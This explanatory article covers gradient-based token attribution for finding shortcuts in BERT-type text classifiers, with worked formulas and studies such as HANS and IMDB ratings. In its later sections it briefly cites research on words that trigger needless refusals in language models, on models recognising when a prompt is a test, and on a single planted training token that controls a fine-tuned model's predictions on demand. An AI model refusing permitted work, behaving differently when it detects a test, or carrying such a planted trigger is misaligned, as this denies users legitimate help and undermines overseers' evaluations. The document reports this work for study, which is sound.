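# Token-level gradient attribution for finding shortcuts in text models, and why it misses multi-token patterns

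## Text classifiers, shortcuts and the gradient score of a token

Token-level gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining the predictions of neural networks that process text. For a given text and prediction, these methods give each token (a word or piece of a word) a score for its influence on the prediction. They compute the score from the gradient, a quantity from calculus that is also used to train the network. Developers use these scores mostly for debugging. For example, if a director's name scores higher than every other word in a film review, the network may have learned to judge the review by who made the film instead of what the reviewer thought of it.

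Most of the evidence concerns text classifiers, which assign a whole text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a review. Much of it concerns a single network, BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018. BERT is much smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, but networks of its type are still a sensible choice for classification. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared members of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The small networks were about as accurate, often more so, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger chatbot models have come out since and prices have fallen, so the exact gap will have changed. A review from the middle of the year, *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), nonetheless recommends BERT-type models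 wherever the input is bounded and the output is a label. They also suit gradient methods because computing a gradient requires the network's weights, which developers have for an open model but usually not for one behind a commercial interface.

### From text to label

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how BERT assigns a label to a text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, while a rare name may be split into two or three pieces. Each entry has an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers learned during training, to which the network adds numbers that encode the token's position. From then on the network works only with these vectors, which pass through twelve layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the vectors of all the other tokens, to its left and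 to its right. By the last layer, the vector for "great" in "not great" differs from the vector for "great" in "great fun".

Classification needs one vector for the whole text. BERT gets it from a special marker token that the tokenizer puts in front of every input. A small add-on called the classifier head multiplies the marker's final vector by a table of weights to produce one number, called a logit, for each class. A logit can take any value, and a higher one means more support for its class. A final function converts the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. With two classes, that function can be the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a logit of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 into about 0.88 and a logit of 5 into about 0.99.

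BERT first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text. A developer then fine-tunes it by training the head, and usually some or all of the layers below it, on labelled examples of the task. Most of the shortcuts in a film-review classifier arise during fine-tuning.

### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy hides them

Fine-tuning rewards a network for predicting the right labels, whether or not it does so in the way the developer intended. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that one would not expect to hold if the data shifted slightly. Many papers call the same thing reliance on a spurious correlation.

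*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a shortcut. A reviewer calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but adds that this time he fell flat, and the classifier wrongly labels the review positive. Changing only "Spielberg" to "Lee" or "Scott" flips the label to negative. The name had often appeared in positive reviews in the training data, and the classifier had learned to treat it as a sign of praise. The word "great" presumably also pushed the prediction toward positive, so the name may not have been enough on its own, but the swap shows that it changed the label.

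An ordinary accuracy test generally can't catch this. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain why with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same regularities as the training set can't show which rule the network had learned, however large the test set is.

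Developers usually make their test set by setting aside a random part of the data they collected. If film reviews that mention Spielberg tend to be positive in the training data, they will tend to be positive in the test set too, so the shortcut also raises the test score. The test accuracy is a correct measure of performance, but only on data similar to the training data.

Counting words in the training data does not show which cues a classifier relies on either, so a developer has to examine the classifier itself. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) analyzes MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is labeled "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. A network trained on the data may or may not learn this association. Ravuru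 and Srivastava found cues for contradiction that BERT exploited but RoBERTa, which has the same architecture, did not, although both were trained on the same pairs.

### The gradient as sensitivity

Gradients can be used on text because embeddings are lists of ordinary numbers, which can be changed in small steps even though there is no word a hundredth of the way from "Spielberg" to "Lee".

Write $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the embeddings of the $n$ tokens in an input and $f(x)$ for the logit of the class under study. Take one of the 768 numbers in one embedding and nudge it by a tiny amount. The logit changes by roughly that amount times a constant, and the constant is the derivative of $f$ with respect to that number. The 768 derivatives for token $i$ together form the gradient with respect to its embedding, $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$. If every embedding moves by a small step $\delta_i$, then

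$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot \delta_i$$

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, yields the gradients for all tokens at once. This makes the methods cheap.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied gradient scores, a method from computer vision, to pre-BERT sentiment classifiers. In "I hate the movie", the gradient was large at "hate" and small elsewhere, as it should be. But in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", their simplest network had large gradients only in the second clause, yet it labelled the sentence very negative. The same network labelled the second clause positive when given it alone, so the first clause must have determined the negative label,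 and its low scores were misleading. Li and colleagues concluded that a first derivative is a rough approximation and may fail where the network is strongly nonlinear.

A gradient is still 768 numbers per token, and a ranking needs one. The two simplest ways of getting there have quite different meanings.

**Grad-L2** takes the length of the gradient vector:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j} \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} \right)^2}$$

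This is the fastest rate at which the logit can change as the embedding of token $i$ moves in any direction. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) explain in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* that gradient size picks out the words that need to change least to affect the score most. Grad-L2 is a length, so it is never negative, and words that support the prediction and words that oppose it can both score high.

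**Gradient times input** takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Denil and colleagues derived this product by taking the derivative with respect to the word instead of its embedding. A word can be represented as a long list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, and the derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product above. The score can also be read as an estimate based on the approximation for small steps. Shrinking the embedding of token $i$ to zero is a step of $-x_i$, so the score estimates how far the logit would fall as a result. The estimate can be poor because this step is not small. The score is positive for tokens that raise the logit and negative for tokens that lower it.

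Grad-L2 and gradient times input can give very different scores. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and two tokens both had the embedding $(2, -1)$. The gradient is $(0.5, 1)$ at the first token and $(-1, 0.5)$ at the second. Grad-L2 gives both tokens a score of about 1.12. Gradient times input gives the first $1 - 1 = 0$ and the second $-2 - 0.5 = -2.5$. A developer who looks only at the largest positive gradient-times-input scores would miss both tokens.

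### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Both scores depend on the gradient at a single point, the actual input, and this gradient can be zero even when the input has changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output equals $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

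This is called saturation, and something similar can happen in a review with a dozen damning phrases. The classifier's confidence is already so high that a slight change to any one phrase barely changes the output, so each phrase looks unimportant by its gradient score.

Integrated Gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline $b$, an input that stands for "no information", and runs in a straight line to the real input:

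$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient over the path, and multiplying it by the distance travelled gives the token's share of the change in the output. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough.

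The scores can again be positive or negative, and their sum over all tokens equals $f(x) - f(b)$, the logit for the real input minus the logit for the baseline. Developers can use this property, called completeness, to check the arithmetic. If the sum is off, they need more points. Completeness doesn't establish that the total is divided correctly among the tokens, and Sundararajan and colleagues defended their division by arguing from axioms that they said any fair division should satisfy. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes counterexamples to some of the original claims that only Integrated Gradients satisfies those axioms, then proves uniqueness under other sets of axioms.

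The need for a baseline is a weakness when the input is text. A black image is a reasonable way to represent the absence of input, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended embeddings of all zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though they acknowledged that such an input doesn't correspond to any actual text. Another common choice is BERT's mask token, the placeholder for hidden words in its first stage of training. The choice matters because the scores describe a difference from the baseline, and a token whose embedding equals the baseline always scores zero.

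All three methods can also differentiate the probability instead of the logit. For a two-class model with a sigmoid, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. At the actual input this factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the ranking by Grad-L2 or gradient times input. For Integrated Gradients, the factor varies along the path, so the ranking can change. Bastings and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments.

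The usual alternative without gradients is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which makes many copies of the text with random tokens hidden or deleted and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to predict those outputs based on the tokens left in each copy, and uses each token's weight as its score.

### Which score to believe

These methods can give conflicting scores for the same input. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT classifier labelled the sentiment of a film review containing the name "eastwood". Grad-L2 gave the name the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a score in the middle. A developer could not tell from these results whether the classifier relied on famous names.

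In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against trusting an explanation because it looks sensible. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the model, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model works. A faithful ranking may also look absurd, with a director's name above "awful". Someone looking for shortcuts could wrongly dismiss that ranking, when the name's high position is evidence of a shortcut.

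Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so one can always find a counterexample, and it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task. People cannot judge this themselves, because if they knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Researchers have therefore turned to planted shortcuts, which are cues they insert into the training data so that they know the right explanation in advance.

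Colouring each word by its score also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, and calculating the scores more accurately does not remove that assumption. It may be close enough to true for a lone name, but it is plainly false for a rating like "3 out of 10", where the number means little without its neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that their method did not address interactions between inputs, meaning the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects.

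Researchers hold four views on how much this matters for finding shortcuts. The first is that token scores are enough for word-level cues, because a developer who sees the right tokens at the top of the ranking can work out the rest. Bastings and colleagues' recommendation of Grad-L2 for BERT fits this view. The second is that if tokens act in combination, the method must score the combination. The third is that developers should write each suspected shortcut as an explicit rule and test whether the model follows it. Ravuru and Srivastava do this with short programs that check a text for a pattern and edits that remove the pattern. The fourth is that developers should look for evidence in the training examples that taught the model its rule, or in the network components that carry it out, rather than in the input text.

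## Shortcuts made of phrases, word pairs and overlap

The choice among these four views matters mainly because classifiers pick up patterns that span several tokens, as well as single words. The tokens may form a fixed phrase. Two words may be informative only when both are present, or only in a certain order. When the input consists of two texts, the cue can be a match between them. Other cues, such as the length or layout of a text, are not words. Researchers have tested some of these kinds of cue thoroughly on real classifiers, but have hardly tested others outside artificial data.

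### Ratings in film reviews

IMDB is a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Some reviews include a numeric rating, such as "7/10" or "3 out of 10", which is an obvious cue to the label, but only as a phrase. Bastings and colleagues point out that "3", "out", "of" and "10" do not indicate a negative review when they are far apart or in another order.

Bastings and colleagues also write that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating. They cite two papers for this, but those papers support a weaker claim.

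Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to rewrite 2,500 IMDB reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Changing the rating, for example from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, was one of the eight common kinds of edit they found. So people treat a rating as part of what makes a review positive or negative. The paper doesn't test whether a classifier relies on ratings.

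*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) came closer, though its classifier was RoBERTa-large, not BERT. MiCE searches for a small edit that changes a classifier's prediction. It first trains a second network, the editor, to fill gaps in a review so that the result fits a given label. It then blanks out the tokens with the largest gradients, has the editor fill them in, and looks for the smallest share of blanks that flips the prediction. When the editor was trained on randomly placed gaps instead of gaps chosen by gradient, the average edit grew from 17% of a review's length to 26%.

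MiCE flipped the prediction for all 5,000 IMDB reviews in the test. One review praised the film's characters and its "outstanding acting abilities" and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the prediction went from positive to negative. To check whether this was an isolated case, Ross and colleagues took the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review and listed the words that MiCE removed or inserted unusually often for their frequency. For edits toward a negative prediction, the top removals were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", ahead of "enjoyable". For edits toward a positive prediction, the top removal was "4/10".

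Ross and colleagues concluded only that the classifier may ignore the content of a review when it has a score. That caution seems right, because they kept only the smallest edits. This selected for strong cues, so their lists don't show how often a rating overrides the text. They also didn't test whether the classifier needs the whole phrase. The edit from "7/10" to "4/10" left the "/10" in place, and the lists also include a bare "4" and a bare "9", although these may come from ratings written some other way.

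### Word pairs and word order

In a pure word-pair shortcut, neither word predicts the label alone. Bastings and colleagues built such shortcuts from artificial tokens, but natural ones are hard to find. Ravuru and Srivastava extracted word pairs from MNLI, such as "was" in the first sentence with "no" in the second, which is associated with contradiction. BERT's predictions changed when edits removed the pair. But negation in the second sentence predicts contradiction by itself, so "no" may account for most of the effect.

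Classifiers often seem to manage without word order. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned BERT-type models kept most of their accuracy on MNLI after researchers shuffled the words, deleted all the nouns, or deleted all the verbs. It also reports similar tests on eight large language models, all of which showed the same shortcut pattern. These experiments suggest that the models rely on word order less than human readers do. They don't rule out shortcuts that depend on order, because a model that does well on shuffled text may still use order when it is available.

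### Overlap between two sentences

The best-documented multi-token shortcut depends on matching words between two texts. In MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, each example is a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither). A hypothesis that follows from a premise often repeats its words, so a model could do well by answering "entailment" whenever the words match, whatever the sentences mean.

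*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three increasingly narrow heuristics based on word overlap. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The subsequence heuristic requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken run of words from the premise. The constituent heuristic also requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

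They had reason to expect models to learn these rules. Among the roughly 393,000 training pairs in MNLI, they counted 2,158 entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis came from the premise, and only 261 pairs with the same overlap and a different label. Even those 261 were weak evidence against the overlap rule, because in 133 of them the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could answer "contradiction" when only the premise has a negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else. Pairs with full overlap but no entailment seem to be rare in machine-written text as well. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) used a language model to rewrite MNLI pairs, and at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were of this kind.

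A random sample of MNLI would contain too few of these pairs to reveal the problem, so McCoy and colleagues wrote a test set, HANS, in which they are common. For each heuristic, they made five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without using the premise. They used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant constructions. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

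BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Its accuracy on HANS was as follows.

| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | BERT where the heuristic is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
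| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. BERT's accuracy varied within these averages. It got every pair wrong in which the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". But it correctly labelled about half the pairs in which the hypothesis repeated a clause that need not be true because it followed a word like "if" or "unless".

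The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the answer was entailment, whereas nearly all of BERT's errors were in the same direction.

McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training data. When they added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to MNLI, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. BERT may partly have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. It handled some of the unseen ones well. But when none of the passive sentences in training entailed the hypothesis, it scored 0% on passives that did. It had probably replaced one shortcut with another, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

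All of this evidence is behavioural. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the test cannot show how BERT would treat similar sentences that share fewer words. Ravuru and Srivastava have since tested this by rewording MNLI pairs to reduce the overlap without changing how their meanings were related. The probability BERT assigned to entailment fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on how they defined overlap. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that BERT uses the overlap itself.

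BERT still scores about as low on HANS as it did in 2019, but newer models score higher. BERT's original accuracy, averaged over the six cells, was about 55%. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, retrained it ten times and got an average of 52%, with about 95% of the pairs labelled as entailment. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report 52.4% for BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining. Min and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o without any examples, and it scored 82%. GPT-4o is several generations old, so its score doesn't show how well current models would do. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested chatbot-style models on a similar set of tests called Shortcut Suite, and found that putting a few solved examples in the prompt was not enough to remove the shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* still uses both HANS and Shortcut Suite.

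### Length and formatting

In MNLI, a hypothesis more than one and a half times as long as its premise tends to be neutral, presumably because a longer sentence adds details that the premise neither confirms nor denies. Ravuru and Srivastava found that both BERT and RoBERTa exploit this. When they edited pairs so that the hypothesis was no longer this long relative to the premise, BERT's probability for "neutral" fell by 11 points on average. They acknowledge that shortening a sentence also changes its words, so some of the drop may have another cause. No single token is the cue, because every word in the pair affects the relative length of the two sentences.

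The evidence on formatting is weaker. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers that people preferred or rejected, for patterns that predict the preference. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved features other than particular words, mainly the length and formatting of the rejected answers. They did not test a model on these patterns, so the finding applies only to the data.

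### One token can be enough

This doesn't mean that most shortcuts are complicated. The director's name in the Spielberg example is a single word, and recent evidence shows that single tokens can also matter in much larger models. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) inserted tokens such as dates, country names and scraps of HTML into training texts according to their labels. He then fine-tuned language models on these texts with LoRA, a popular, efficient method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. One injected token was enough to control the model's predictions on demand.

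The token's type and position in the text made little difference, and neither longer training nor a larger model gave immunity. A higher rank, meaning larger added matrices, made the model rely more on the token when injection was light but made it more robust when injection was heavy. Mateos Salles also tried cleaning the texts with paraphrasing and grammar-correction tools, but enough of the tokens survived to compromise the models.

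This experiment supports the view that a ranking of single tokens is often all a developer needs. However, its cues were planted to predict the label, so it measures how easily a model learns a one-token shortcut when the data contain one, but not how common such shortcuts are in ordinary datasets compared with phrases or overlap.

### Which correlations are spurious

Researchers also disagree about which of these cues deserve to be called spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues took a strict position in *Competency Problems* (2021). They argued that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label on its own, because its context can always change what it contributes. If $x_i$ stands for the presence of a word and there are $K$ possible labels, then for every label $y$

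$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{K}$$

Any departure from this is an artifact of how people collected the data. On this view, the associations of "amazing" and "Spielberg" with positive reviews are both spurious, since a reviewer can write "amazing" in a sentence that pans the film. Collecting more data does not help because, as Ravuru and Srivastava summarise the argument, biases in the annotation process make such correlations more pronounced as a dataset grows.

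In reply, Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) used a toy grammar to show that a word's correlation with a label and the label's dependence on that word can each occur without the other. For example, a name can appear more often in positive reviews even though replacing it would leave them just as positive. The word "not" might be equally common in positive and negative reviews, and so look harmless by the formula above, even though inserting it into a sentence can reverse the meaning. Since nearly every word in a real dataset correlates with the label to some degree, Eisenstein concluded that statistics alone cannot pick out the correlations that threaten a model's reliability, and that someone has to apply knowledge of the task.

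Kaushik and colleagues had already used a criterion close to Eisenstein's. They considered a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label, and they used their human editors to identify such features. Editors who reversed a review's sentiment left words like "horror" and "romantic" alone, yet simple linear classifiers had given these words high weights. One such classifier got 80% of the original reviews right but only 51% of the rewritten ones, no better than guessing. BERT, trained on the same 1,700 reviews, dropped only from 87% to 82%.

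For a developer, Eisenstein's position is more useful. A tool that flagged every word associated with a label would list words like "excellent" and "awful", which a sentiment classifier should respond to. This happened with IMDB, where Ravuru and Srivastava's statistical search returned only words of praise and blame. When they tested eight of these patterns by editing them out of reviews, none had a significant effect on BERT's predictions. They took this as evidence that their test correctly clears words that belong to the task. But the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so they may well have replaced "stupid" with another negative word each time, and BERT could pass the test while relying heavily on such words.

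The ratings are a harder case. Human editors changed them when reversing a review's sentiment, so they are not spurious by Kaushik and colleagues' criterion. The IMDB dataset's labels also come from reviewers' star ratings, with 4 or below counted as negative and 7 or above as positive. A classifier that labels a glowing review ending in "4/10" as negative therefore gives the same label as the dataset. Relying on the rating can lead to mistakes in texts where the number means something else, such as a review that quotes another critic's "4/10" to disagree with it.

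## Using token scores to search for shortcut words

Several practical advantages support the view that token scores are enough for word-level cues. Scoring a whole dataset with Grad-L2 takes roughly as much compute as one more round of training on it. Developers don't have to guess in advance which cues to look for, as McCoy and colleagues did when they wrote HANS. The results are also easy to check. A developer who sees "Spielberg" near the top of a list can look up how often the name appears in positive training reviews, or replace it and see whether the prediction changes.

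Bastings and colleagues add that token scores suit word-level cues because a highlight can only mark words. They doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted tokens. But they think cues made of particular words are probably the most important problem these scores can help with.

Researchers still use token scores to search for shortcut words, including in newer language models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, pooled Integrated Gradients scores over 300 prompts to list tokens that make a model classify a prompt as a test. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses Integrated Gradients and two other methods to find words that trigger needless refusals. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes earlier work that used Integrated Gradients to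 show that automatic essay graders respond to trigger words.

However, the scores for a single text can mislead. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) gives the example of a sentence pair labelled "contradiction" in which "not" has a very high score. The model may ignore the context whenever "not" appears, or it may have interpreted this pair correctly. A developer could find out by looking through many highlighted pairs, which is tedious, or by combining the scores from many texts.

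### Ranking the words of a whole corpus

Wang and colleagues built a pipeline that turns token scores into a list of suspected shortcuts. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) had earlier trained a second classifier to separate spurious words from genuine ones, which required words already labelled by people. Instead of using those labels, the newer pipeline compares datasets and runs a test with synonyms.

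The pipeline starts by scoring every word in a corpus. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues did not use gradients for this. They used attention scores, which are weights inside BERT that control how much each token contributes to the update of another token's vector. They took the weights that feed into the final vector of the marker token used for classification. They multiplied each weight by the probability of the predicted label and gave it a minus sign if the label was negative. Then they averaged the results for each word over the corpus, rescaled the averages and took logarithms. Some rare words got very high scores by accident, so they subtracted a penalty:

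$$\hat{I}_t = I'_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)}$$

Here $I'_t$ is the logarithm of the rescaled average for word $t$, $c_t$ is the number of times the word occurs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues say the method is not very sensitive to $\lambda$, but the top-50 lists for $\lambda = 4$ and $\lambda = 10$ shared only 56% of their words. The logarithm is defined only for positive numbers, so the formula as written seems to leave out words that lean toward negative predictions. That may be why the top words they print for film and restaurant reviews are mostly praise, such as "terrific" and "awesome".

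At this point the list mixes shortcuts with words that a sentiment classifier should use. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task, rescaled both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted the second set from the first. For example, if "great" scores 0.95 on film reviews and 0.90 on restaurant reviews, the difference is 0.05. If "Spielberg" scores 0.90 and 0.20, the difference is 0.70, so "Spielberg" moves up the list and "great" moves down.

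Words like "ambitious" also move up, because they are common praise for films but rare in restaurant reviews. The last step therefore replaces each suspected word with synonyms from word vectors and two knowledge bases, and compares the classifier's accuracy before and after. Wang and colleagues reasoned that replacing a genuine word should hardly change accuracy, since the meaning stays about the same, so they removed words from the list if the change was small. In one kitchen-product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. The new sentence, about keeping "loaf I made fresh", is slightly odd English, so the awkward wording may have caused some of these flips.

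### How many of the words were shortcuts

Three crowd workers saw each word on the resulting lists in several sentences and judged whether it determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that counted as shortcuts after each step. SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Dataset | After scoring | After comparing datasets | After replacing with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
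| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon kitchen products | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores alone were a poor guide to shortcuts in film reviews, where only one of the top 50 words was a shortcut. Comparing datasets added one more, and most of the improvement came from the synonyms. Even then, the workers considered about two thirds of the words on the list genuine. A developer would still have to check the list by hand, although 50 words is not much work.

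The perfect precision for kitchen products is not very impressive, because a list of random nouns would probably have scored well too. The workers judged whether each word determines sentiment, and the list consisted largely of words like "utensils" and brand names like "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex", which hardly ever do. Precision in this test measures how well the pipeline filters out sentiment words. The evidence that the classifier relies on the remaining words comes from the attention scores and the synonym test.

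An experiment on occupations gives better evidence, because the researchers knew which words to expect. The classifier predicted from short biographies whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The dataset's creators had removed 90% of the female surgeons and male physicians to make the classifier more likely to rely on gender. They also listed 12 words, such as "she" and "mr", that it should not use. Six of the pipeline's top ten words were on that list, and nine of the 12 were in its top 50. The other four in the top ten were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices".

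Wang and colleagues then hid the shortcut words during training. The gap in accuracy between men's and women's biographies fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9, but overall accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.7%. The gap narrowed mostly because accuracy on women's biographies dropped by 7 points. When they hid the words at test time as well, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, but the gap widened again to 4.6 points.

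### Attention scores and gradient scores

Wang and colleagues used gradients only in a follow-up experiment, where they replaced attention with Integrated Gradients and got similar precision. For the top 50 words, precision was 0.34 with Integrated Gradients and 0.32 with attention on SST-2, and 0.60 and 0.56 on Yelp. For the top ten, it was 0.30 and 0.40 on SST-2, and 0.50 and 0.60 on Yelp, a difference of one word on each dataset. So the pipeline works about equally well with either score. This doesn't establish that either score is faithful, because the later steps do much of the filtering.

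In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether gradient scores track a classifier's reliance on particular words. They studied hate speech detection with BERT-type classifiers and newer language models such as Qwen3-4B. For each comment, they took the highest score of any word naming a race, gender or religion. They then replaced that group with another and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Grad-L2 was among the best methods at identifying the predictions that changed most. Signed scores, computed by averaging over the embedding's dimensions, did considerably worse, which the researchers think is because the sign is hard to get right.

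With Qwen3-4B, the half of the predictions with the highest Grad-L2 scores changed by 5.0 percentage points on average after the swap, and the other half changed by 0.1. The correlation between being in the top half and the size of the change was only 0.19, but this was better than asking a language model to judge which predictions were biased. With the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the correlation was 0.05 when the model was asked directly and at most 0.09 when it was asked to pick out the decisive words.

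These results support using gradient scores for single words, including in models newer than BERT. However, the experiment started from a list of identity words, so it tested the scores on words already suspected of being shortcuts. The scores were also unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Measuring the effect of the swaps on a validation set worked better and usually took less computation.

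### When two datasets share a shortcut

Comparing datasets requires a second one from another domain. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that this data can be expensive to collect, and they instead compared each word's nearest neighbours among the model's vectors before and after fine-tuning. In one experiment, they kept only training reviews in which "movie" appeared with a negative label. The word's neighbours included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards.

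They scored this by measuring how much more positive or negative the neighbours had become. "Movie" scored 67.4 after the biased training and 0.09 after training on an unbiased sample, while "film", which they had not tied to a label, scored 0.03 both times. But the calculation used a reference classifier trained on the unbiased sample, so the experiment still needed some clean data.

A second dataset may not help if it contains the same shortcut. A director's name is unlikely to be a shortcut in restaurant reviews, but datasets that people made in the same way are more likely to share shortcuts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied two such datasets, MNLI and the older SNLI. For both, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The workers seem to have saved time with similar tricks,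 such as adding a negation to produce a contradiction. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses got 67% right on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, while always guessing the most common label would have got about 35%.

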